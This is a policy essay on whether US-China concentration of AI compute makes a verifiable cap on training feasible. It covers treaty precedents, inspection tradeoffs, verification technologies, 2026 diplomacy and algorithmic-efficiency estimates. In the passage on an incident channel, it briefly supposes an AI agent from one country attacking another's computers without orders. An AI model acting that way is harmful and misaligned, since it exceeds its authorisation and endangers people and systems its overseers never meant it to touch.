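The standard terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were enough to persuade countries with little to gain from nuclear weapons, such as Mexico and Senegal, to join. Others needed separate deals. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying an unfinished reactor and promised to keep its troops in South Korea. A few countries had so much to gain from weapons that neither the standard terms nor a separate deal was enough, and the nuclear powers punished them for staying out.

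Denying chips to a country raises *d*, because it is a sanction, and raises *c*, because it makes an independent AI project more expensive. This helps an AI agreement as long as the country has no other supplier. The members could not easily use the same sanction against the Netherlands or Taiwan, so they would have to offer those governments more. The South Korean case suggests that the extra inducement might be unrelated to the technology. MIRI's inducements, which are mostly chips, computing and help with costs, may not be enough for a government worried about invasion.

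Verdier also describes a loophole that an AI agreement could easily repeat. At first, countries outside the treaty could buy nuclear material under weaker checks than members faced, covering only the plant that received it. The United States and the Soviet Union closed the loophole by demanding full inspections from non-members too. They could do this because together they had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel, which lasted only until 1977. Belfield thinks chip suppliers are in a better position. Each dual-use item that the main group of nuclear exporters controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Having so few suppliers makes the present monopoly stronger, but it doesn't follow that the monopoly will last longer.

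The nuclear powers also promised to pursue disarmament. Verdier notes that the two superpowers never kept this promise, which has been a sticking point at every review conference. Outside states would have reason to want the core states' duties, and the benefits those states promised, to start at the same time as the embargo.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The nearest precedent for a deal among a few powers is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which bound the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Members had to tell one another when they started a replacement ship and how large it would be, but there were no inspectors. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign observers could watch.

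The treaty also limited what members could supply to outsiders. A member's shipyards could not build another country a warship larger than members could have themselves, and no member could transfer its own warships to a foreign navy. Few outsiders could build a battleship on their own, so the five members did not need the rest of the world to sign. One extra battleship in an outsider's navy would also have done much less harm than one dangerous AI model.

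The five members largely stopped competing in battleships for more than a decade, which shows that a narrow agreement can restrain the strongest powers. But they kept competing in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A cap on training would similarly leave states free to compete through better algorithms and longer computation when models are used.

The treaty ended because one of its members, Japan, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Many Japanese naval officers had resented being held to 60% of the American tonnage. China hosts only about 14% as much AI compute as the United States, so an agreement that froze the present distribution would hold China to a far lower ratio than Japan's.

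## Whether the core states would let each other inspect

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would need people or devices inside some of the other's most valuable buildings, because satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are computing. Compliance with the Washington Naval Treaty was easier to check, since spies and newspapers could count battleships. The concentration argument assumes that both states would accept such access.

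### Two conditions for an inspection agreement

Rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, although both would save money by doing so. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state could remove the fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. But inspectors who can confirm compliance also see other things, and these may help their own government to attack or to arm more effectively. An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions:

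- *Transparency*: inspectors must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating does not pay.
- *Security*: what inspectors learn must not be so useful that their government would do better to break the agreement and exploit it.

Coe and Vaynman's formal model is a bargaining game with many rounds, but a simpler version with invented numbers shows how the conditions can conflict. Suppose the United States and China ban large training runs. Let *a* be the access that American inspectors have to Chinese computing, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and let their chance of detecting a banned run be 0.8*a*. An undetected run would gain China 40 points, and getting caught would cost it 60. China complies if

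60 × 0.8*a* ≥ 40 × (1 − 0.8*a*),

which means that *a* must be at least 0.5. Now suppose that whatever else the inspectors learn would be worth 50*a* points to the United States if it left the agreement and raced, while staying in is worth 30. The United States stays if 50*a* ≤ 30, so *a* can be at most 0.6. Any access between 0.5 and 0.6 satisfies both governments.

If the same data centres also serve China's military, what the inspectors learn might be worth 100*a*. Access could then be no higher than 0.3, but detecting cheating would still require 0.5, so no level of access would work, even if both governments preferred an honest agreement to a race. The United States would face the same problem with Chinese inspectors. Coe and Vaynman find similar results when both sides can arm and inspect.

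The access inspectors need also depends on what the rule requires. If a secret run would give China a decisive lead worth 240 points, inspectors would need complete access to deter it. If the rule merely required states to declare large runs, hiding one might be worth only 10 points, and access of 0.18 would be enough. That rule would also be worth less to the United States. If it were worth 20 points instead of 30, the ceiling on access would be 0.2 even with military work in the buildings, which is just high enough for an agreement. Coe and Vaynman make a similar argument that limiting a state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than banning them completely, because cheating on the limit shifts the balance of power less.

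They also show that if inspections revealed nothing else of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspectors could have as much access as they needed, and cheating would be no harder to respond to than arming openly. The main obstacle is therefore the other military information that inspectors pick up.

Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of the presidential palaces, where Saddam Hussein lived, and of the Special Security Office, which handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. A Chinese refusal to open a data centre that also served an intelligence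 agency would be just as hard to interpret.

A more hopeful example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. In the numerical example, a device that cut the value of the inspectors' discoveries from 100*a* to 40*a* would raise the ceiling on access from 0.3 to 0.75.

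Coe and Vaynman support their theory with arms races that made up almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries. Their cases show that the problem has blocked important agreements, but three historical settings are too few to show how often it decides the outcome.

One of their predictions is that an open state and a closed one will want different amounts of inspection, because open societies are easier to monitor from outside. That is a problem for the United States and China. During the Cold War, the United States pressed for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them, partly for this reason. Public trackers now have far more information about American data centres than about Chinese ones, so Beijing would learn less from inspections than Washington and reveal more.

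### Where training clusters fit

The severity of this conflict depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by two features. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors are likely to see.

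| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and recent space technology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". Of the five technologies they place there, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing verification system.

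They leave out components such as microprocessors, so they do not classify training clusters. But they expect military AI systems to fall in the dead zone, because these will resemble civilian systems and an inspector would have to study their inner workings to tell them apart. A training cap instead separates training runs above a limit from all other work, whether the developer is military or civilian.

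A large cluster is easy to recognise from outside by its size and power supply, but a banned run inside it uses the same chips and much of the same software as a permitted one, and an operator can switch between them within hours. A single cluster can also have many uses, such as training one company's model, answering queries from another's customers and analysing intercepted messages for a government. Training clusters are therefore close to missile silos if a rule concerns how many chips a state has and where they are, but they fall in the dead zone if it concerns what those chips compute.

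That classification is discouraging for a cap, but two precedents suggest that states can tolerate some exposure of commercial secrets. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. They also saw that inspections would make a Soviet attack less likely by letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention covers an industry with customers throughout the economy, and chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. But in both cases the inspected facilities held few military secrets beyond the programme under inspection, and inspecting clusters that also do intelligence or military work would reveal more.

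Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspections of both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still used large, well-known launch sites, and the Americans stopped demanding inspections.

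An AI agreement could try to create a similar separation by requiring developers to do all large training runs in dedicated data centres and keeping military work elsewhere. Inspectors could then examine the training sites without seeing much else. But they would also need to know what the military data centres were doing, unless those centres were too small for a banned run. Neither government is likely to keep its military computing that small.

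### How better monitoring can hurt

Better technology could detect more violations with less access, but Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that it can also leave less room for agreement. He considers a deal under which the United States and China would have to declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let monitors check them. The checks might use chip inventories, records of how busy the chips were and network traffic data.

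The AI tools that help a monitor find an undeclared run can also extract secrets from innocuous records. A series of compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing is. A monitor could combine these clues with satellite images, job advertisements and published research. It could also store the records and analyse them years later with better tools, so a government deciding what to hand over has to consider future methods too.

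In the numerical example, suppose that new tools raise the chance of detection from 0.8*a* to *a*, and raise the value of what else the inspectors learn from 50*a* to 80*a*. The minimum access falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but the maximum falls from 0.6 to 0.375, so no level of access is acceptable. Better tools help only if they improve detection more than they improve spying.

Daley expects a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts access to its data, which leaves its rival less sure of compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand closer checks, which makes the first government fear spying more.

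He draws the political part of this argument from the history of nuclear test bans. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government thought it could accept, and neither came from a seismologist. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

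Governments would have similar arguments about how large an undeclared AI training run inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly. Speed matters because a monitor who detects a run after the developer has copied the finished model can only report that the agreement has failed. The largest clusters could pass the cap in MIRI's draft within hours, so monthly visits would come too late. Enforcing a cap that low would require continuous monitoring, which also reveals the most about a laboratory's work.

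Daley assumes, without trying to prove it, that both governments want warning of what the other is doing. Both may want it if each expects any lead to be temporary, but a leader that expects a lasting advantage has little reason to take part. He also says that his two-country case is meant to isolate the problem and is not a model for a real agreement, which would need other states that host chips and cloud services. Chinese companies, for example, have clusters in Malaysia and Indonesia.

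### Checks that reveal little beyond compliance

Daley proposes a remedy he calls *filterability*. A monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Several groups of researchers have been working on such methods.

In one scheme from Harack and colleagues, data centres would install hardware built only for verification, and the parties would set up a separate data centre that all of them had checked. That second site could examine sensitive records without showing them to anyone.

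A device on a cluster's network could store digital fingerprints of the data passing between the chips, but not the data itself. The developer would declare what the cluster had been doing. Inspectors would choose a few short intervals at random, and the developer would send the code and data for those intervals to the joint data centre. Computers there would repeat the work and compare the resulting fingerprints with the stored ones. The inspectors would learn only whether the fingerprints matched and whether the work was within the rules.

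Checking a random sample of intervals takes much less computation than repeating everything. If 1% of the intervals contained undeclared work, checking 300 intervals at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one that did (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the cluster had recorded a million intervals, those 300 would be 0.03% of its work.

The calculation assumes that the fingerprints cover every chip and every interval, and that repeating the work gives a matching result. But chips can produce slightly different numbers when they perform the same operations in a different order. Both governments would also have to trust the equipment. If American engineers designed it, China would suspect that it also sent secrets to Washington, and Americans would be equally suspicious of a Chinese design.

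A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it, would avoid some of these problems. But producing the proof takes far more computing than the original computation, so it is impractical for an entire frontier training run.

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Because of this independence, a state that defeated one method might still be caught by another. They also warn that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

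| Method | What it could confirm | What else it might reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | That a large data centre exists | Little that is secret | In use |
| Inspectors counting chips | Number of chips and how they are connected | Total capacity and layout | Possible now, with consent |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Undeclared projects | Anything that staff know | Possible now, but depends on staff being safe to talk |
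| Monitoring devices on the network | Whether work matches a declaration | Timing and scale of work | Needs development and testing against a state |
| Repeating samples at a joint data centre | Whether declared work obeyed the rules | Little, if the site is secure | Needs reliable devices and a site that both sides trust |
| Security features in chips | Location or use of a chip | Depends on the design | Partly available, but a well-resourced state could probably defeat current versions |

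Methods for counting chips are ready, but methods that could check computations without exposing them still need research. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that such methods would hold up against a state.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic and call their approaches workable. They argue that research and policy changes now could reduce the cost of verification and the security worries about it. They expect severe political difficulty mainly with detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons. The two views are compatible, since a scheme can be workable in design and still unproven against the Chinese or American intelligence services.

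Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. It discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. According to the paper, these methods vary in maturity, and practical arrangements need more research, testing and contact with the authorities.

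The authors' attention to research that both countries could trust may be as useful as any single method, because neither government is likely to accept a device it had no part in testing. But the authors do not speak for their governments. Scientists from several countries also laid the groundwork for verifying a complete ban on nuclear tests, which Daley notes took them two decades.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

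Official talks have produced much less than the researchers propose. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed talks between their governments on AI safety. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but the United States did not issue a matching statement at the time.

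The U.S. and Chinese governments confirmed a dialogue in September, after Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange by November, and China's State Council in November.

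An incident channel requires hardly any depth, because each government decides what to report and neither has to let the other check. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other without orders. But on 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides had yet to settle the details.

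Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day, and Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", in the words of China's state news agency as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced the more specific understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major operations.

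VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would still have to decide which operations count as major, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is in control.

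Vaynman and Volpe's framework suggests that this rule would be very hard to verify. Inspectors would have to study how each side's weapons and command systems work, which neither is likely to allow. Vaynman and Volpe recommend that states in the dead zone restrict behaviour instead of capabilities, since others can observe an action's effects. That might fail here, because a missile strike looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it. The understanding may still influence how officers plan and train, but it is poor evidence that either government would admit inspectors.

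By late November there was no public report that the promised exchange under the dialogue had taken place, and neither government had announced any verification of AI activities.

American officials have given mixed signals about going further. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that after the summit Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and spoke of "joint guardrails". But Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said the United States must stay ahead. If they mean this, the American government expects the leader to gain a lasting advantage, and Daley thinks that in that case the leader has little reason to accept monitoring.

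AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. Reliable inspections would remove that doubt, but only if the US government accepted them at home.

Politics could change faster than the technology. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by the New Books Network, argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. The missile treaty fits this pattern. The Soviet Union had long opposed inspections, but under new leadership in the 1980s it decided that they would embarrass its armed forces more than weaken them. A future American or Chinese government might make a similar judgement about data centres,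 especially after a serious accident.

### What concentration does to the price

Concentration makes some kinds of verification easier. If most frontier compute is in a few dozen large buildings, the parties can afford permanent inspectors at each one. They could also learn much about hidden capacity by tracking new chips from the factory, without visiting any laboratory. Two governments can design equipment for their own circumstances, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at the missile factory, without satisfying a hundred others.

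But those savings mostly concern counting chips. To find out what a declared cluster is computing, inspectors still need access to its workloads, and concentration can make that access riskier to grant. A building with a million chips is likely to hold more secrets than one with a thousand, and anything inspectors learned would go directly to the state best able to use it. Norway could show American inspectors its training records at little risk to its security, but China could not.

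For a training cap, concentration therefore mainly reduces the number of states that have to bear the burden of a deep agreement. The burden on each state depends on what else its data centres contain, how well monitoring devices can keep that secret from inspectors, and how much the United States and China fear each other. The two governments might accept chip counts and declarations of large training runs using existing methods. There is little evidence that they would accept the continuous monitoring that a strict cap requires, and the devices that might make it acceptable have not yet been shown to work against a hostile state.

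## Algorithmic efficiency and the falling compute threshold

Developers find better training methods and better data every year, so they need less compute to reach the same capability. Even if Washington and Beijing admitted each other's inspectors, the clusters they would need to inspect would keep getting smaller. This threatens two premises of the concentration argument: that dangerous projects need very large amounts of compute, and that they will continue to need them for as long as the agreement has to last.

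If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a capability that takes *C*₀ operations to reach today will take

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. To see what this means in chips, suppose an H100 could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice manages 40% of that. In 90 days it performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁵ needs about 3,200 H100s, which would cost around $100 million at 2025 prices. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, 320 are enough. That takes 2.1 years if *g* is 3, 1.3 years if it is 6, and less than seven months if it is 60.

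Computing also gets cheaper, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much each year. Together with a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, this would cut the price of a fixed capability by a factor of 3.9 a year. After about 20 months, a $10 million cluster would do the work of the $100 million one.

### How fast the requirement falls

The figure of three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error *L* from its number of parameters *N* and the amount of training data *D*:

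*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ.

Here *E* is the error that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then let *N* and *D* count for more each year, so that a recent model performs as if it were larger and trained on more data than an old model of the same size. The growth rates that best fit the historical record give the speed of progress. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. That is a factor of 2.7 a year (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.3), which most writers round to three.

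Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found faster progress. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and related it to training compute *F* by

capability = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. Among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and *k* averaged 0.168, so the compute for a fixed capability fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The weak step is *k*. Only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, had enough data to estimate it. The two older families imply annual gains of four and five times, but the newest implies twenty. Allowing for this, the range is 1 to 50.

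The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, or how quickly later developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it tracks the least compute that any model had so far needed to reach that score and fits a line to these records over time. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

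Individual lines varied from twofold to about 30,000-fold because each rests on only a few models. The author estimates 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. A critic in the comments who considered the method unreliable still forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold in a year. The author also compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute.

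Ho has since given a personal best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He concedes that the 2024 model wrongly assumed that all laboratories are equally efficient at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a critic, argues that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. No existing estimate fully captures improvements in *post-training*, the further training that makes a model useful and, more recently, teaches it to reason at length.

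Several other figures are also close to three or four times a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that their agreement is misleading because they measure different things. For example, the 2024 paper's figure is for the compute used to train a model, while another is for the cost of running one.

### Gains that need large runs

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without well-known improvements. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Adding published estimates for changes the researchers could not test brought the total to a factor of less than 100 at small scale, whereas the 2024 paper implies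 a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

The main exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to the transformer, introduced in 2017. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach higher accuracy. If this trend continues up to the compute budgets of 2023, the saving grows to about 350-fold. Gundlach and colleagues put the total efficiency gain since 2012 at 3,360-fold, or a factor of about 2.1 per year. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose benefit increases with scale: the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

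They conclude that developers with large budgets have gained more from better algorithms than those with small ones. They also think that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress, because researchers confined to small runs might never notice a method that helps only in large ones. Both points support the concentration argument. States outside the agreement that have only small clusters would benefit less from new methods, and a cap on training could slow the progress that would make it less effective.

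But scale-dependent gains do less to keep a given capability out of reach than this suggests. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a 10²²-operation run tenfold and for a 10²⁶-operation run a thousandfold. A capability that used to take 10²⁶ operations now takes 10²³, which is within reach of many more developers. The requirement has fallen fastest for the capabilities that need the most compute, and those are the ones a treaty is likely to be about. Developers under a cap may be less likely to discover such a method, but they can use it once somebody has published it.

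The evidence for scale dependence is also thin. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stayed below 10¹⁸ operations, while the 2023 models in the extrapolation used about 10²². The study omits innovations after 2023, including reasoning models. Its measure of progress also depends on the baseline. The latest transformers seem to get more efficient every year as they grow when compared with an LSTM, but they have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer. Past rates are therefore a poor guide to how many improvements remain.

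Better data may help small developers more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency rose only 1.57-fold a year, but data contributed about three times as much as changes to the models. They suggest that careful selection matters most for small models, which have less capacity to waste on poor text. Anyone can download a public dataset, so this kind of progress does not favour the core states.

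### Clusters too small to find

The important threshold for verification is the point at which a dangerous training run fits in a building that a search could miss. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of a compute agreement to fail as the necessary cluster shrinks. Monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones from the factory both become more expensive, but they involve chips that somebody already knows about.

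Facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts. Searches find far fewer of the smaller ones, which are less distinctive and more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single analysis of public information, so intelligence agencies may do better. But deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

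A limit of 10²⁵ operations is already below the detectable scale. The example run needed about 3,200 H100s, and a developer willing to wait a year would need only about 800. Enforcing such a limit therefore depends on tracking chips, as does enforcing the stricter cap in MIRI's draft.

The chip records are incomplete too. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of the chips that Epoch AI has not linked to a named owner, but that about a million may remain unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100, they could fill ten clusters of 100,000 or about 300 clusters of 3,200. As algorithms become more efficient, a dangerous training run needs less compute, so the same number of untraced chips could support more such runs. To keep the risk constant, the number of untraced chips would have to fall tenfold for every tenfold fall in the compute required.

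Some proposals start from a much higher limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list two that prohibit runs above 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would take about 320,000 H100s for 90 days, and a cluster that large would be hard to hide today. The table shows how long it would take for a capability that now needs 10²⁷ operations to fit on 10,000 H100s, and for one that now needs 10²⁵ to fit on 16, the most that MIRI's draft would allow outside a monitored facility. Both columns assume a 90-day run at 40% of the chips' rated speed.

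| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | 10²⁷ run fits on 10,000 H100s | 10²⁵ run fits on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57-fold | 7.7 years | 11.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 4.7 years | 7.1 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 1.9 years | 3.0 years |
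| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, median | 16-fold | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, weighted average | 60-fold | 0.8 years | 1.3 years |

Which row applies depends partly on whether anyone has already built the dangerous model. Developers who are catching up can learn from a stronger model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a smaller language model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If an agreement stops the leaders before they reach a dangerous capability, other developers have no such model to learn from. The two catch-up rates are therefore more relevant if the agreement comes after a dangerous model has been built, and the slower rates if it comes before.

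Even the slowest rate, 1.57-fold a year, is a problem for a halt that lasts decades. At that rate, a run that needs 320,000 H100s today would need about 40 after twenty years. No one can know whether progress would continue for that long, especially under a cap, but an agreement of that length would have to prepare for the possibility.

### Lowering the threshold

Governments could respond by lowering the threshold as efficiency improves. Scher and Thiergart accept that the amount of monitored compute must either grow or be large from the start. An agreement could lower the threshold on a fixed schedule, so that members would not have to negotiate every reduction.

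Each reduction in the threshold, however, would bring in smaller clusters, and so more owners and more countries. A state that had nothing to inspect when it signed might need resident inspectors at its universities a few years later. The tradeoff between depth and breadth would then return. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics processor were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

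Choosing the right threshold at any given time is also hard. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They found that efficiency varied widely even among models from the same company in the same period. A model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. Some of this variation may reflect specialisation for particular tests, but a limit that is safe for typical training runs could still be much too high for the most efficient ones.

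AI would keep improving under a fixed limit on training compute. On a scale built by Ho and colleagues, frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. On the central estimate, the limit would slow progress by less than half.

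Governments could slow the rest by restricting research, which Barnett thinks would probably be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months. If a ban reduced the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, a tenfold fall in the compute required would take 5.7 years instead of 2.1. That delay could be very useful, but it would not remove the problem. Barnett adds that rules for human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research.

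### Dangers of falling behind and dangers at a fixed level

Another reply is that the countries and companies with the most compute also benefit from better algorithms. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater efficiency. The *access effect* lets more developers reach a given capability, and the *performance effect* lets every developer do more with the compute it has. A large investor reaches a new capability first, and has usually reached a more advanced one by the time a smaller investor catches up to the first.

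The study by Mertens and colleagues supports this picture. It found that training compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, where the compute behind the best-performing models rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Below the frontier, better methods mattered much more. The compute needed to reach a modest score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among the major developers in about two years, and nearly 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. Meanwhile, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and that these runs have now probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

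Whether the leaders' advantage makes the world safer depends on the danger. Some dangers arise when one government has much better AI than its rivals. It might be able to break into their networks or outmanoeuvre their armed forces, and it would keep that advantage even if everyone could cheaply train a model as good as its old one. An agreement to prevent one power from getting too far ahead can therefore focus on the largest clusters, and may be able to raise its compute threshold as the frontier advances.

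Other dangers begin at a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not someone else has a better one. Epoch AI points out that if progress is fast and easy to copy, novices could have enough compute to train such a model soon after the leaders first built one. The concentration argument is much weaker here, because more states become able to produce the danger every year.

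The leaders' head start still has some value. If a leader trains with 100 times as much compute as a follower, and efficiency improves threefold a year, the follower needs about 4.2 years to reach the capability the leader has now. At sixfold the delay is 2.6 years, and at sixtyfold it is 1.1 years. Governments could use the time to prepare vaccines or repair vulnerable software, and the leader's own models might help.

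The same danger can belong in both categories. A bank that constantly updates its defences with the best available AI is mainly at risk from attackers with better AI. A hospital that runs ten-year-old software is at risk from any model above a fixed level of capability, so keeping the leaders ahead does not protect it.

A halt also removes much of the performance effect. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese companies could not train above 10²⁴ operations however many chips they owned. They could keep running their existing models, but they would no longer be training bigger ones to stay ahead of a hidden project elsewhere. The argument that the leaders will stay ahead is therefore better suited to export controls, which hold back other countries while the United States continues to build.

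Algorithmic efficiency therefore weakens the concentration argument mainly for dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability. Those dangers worry MIRI most, and they are why its draft needs such close control over small clusters. For a less ambitious agreement about who is ahead, the relevant projects may need very large amounts of compute for much longer.

### Longer computation after training

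Developers can get round limits on training by having a model compute for longer when it is used, which can replace a good deal of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to *reasoning models*, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost much more to run. If so, a reasoning model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match an older kind of model trained with 10²⁵.

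Some of the measured gain in training efficiency comes from moving computation from training to use. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* counts only training compute but uses reasoning models' scores at their highest effort level. In its comparison of the two Alibaba models, the newer one cost much less to train but more to use, because it produced much longer answers.

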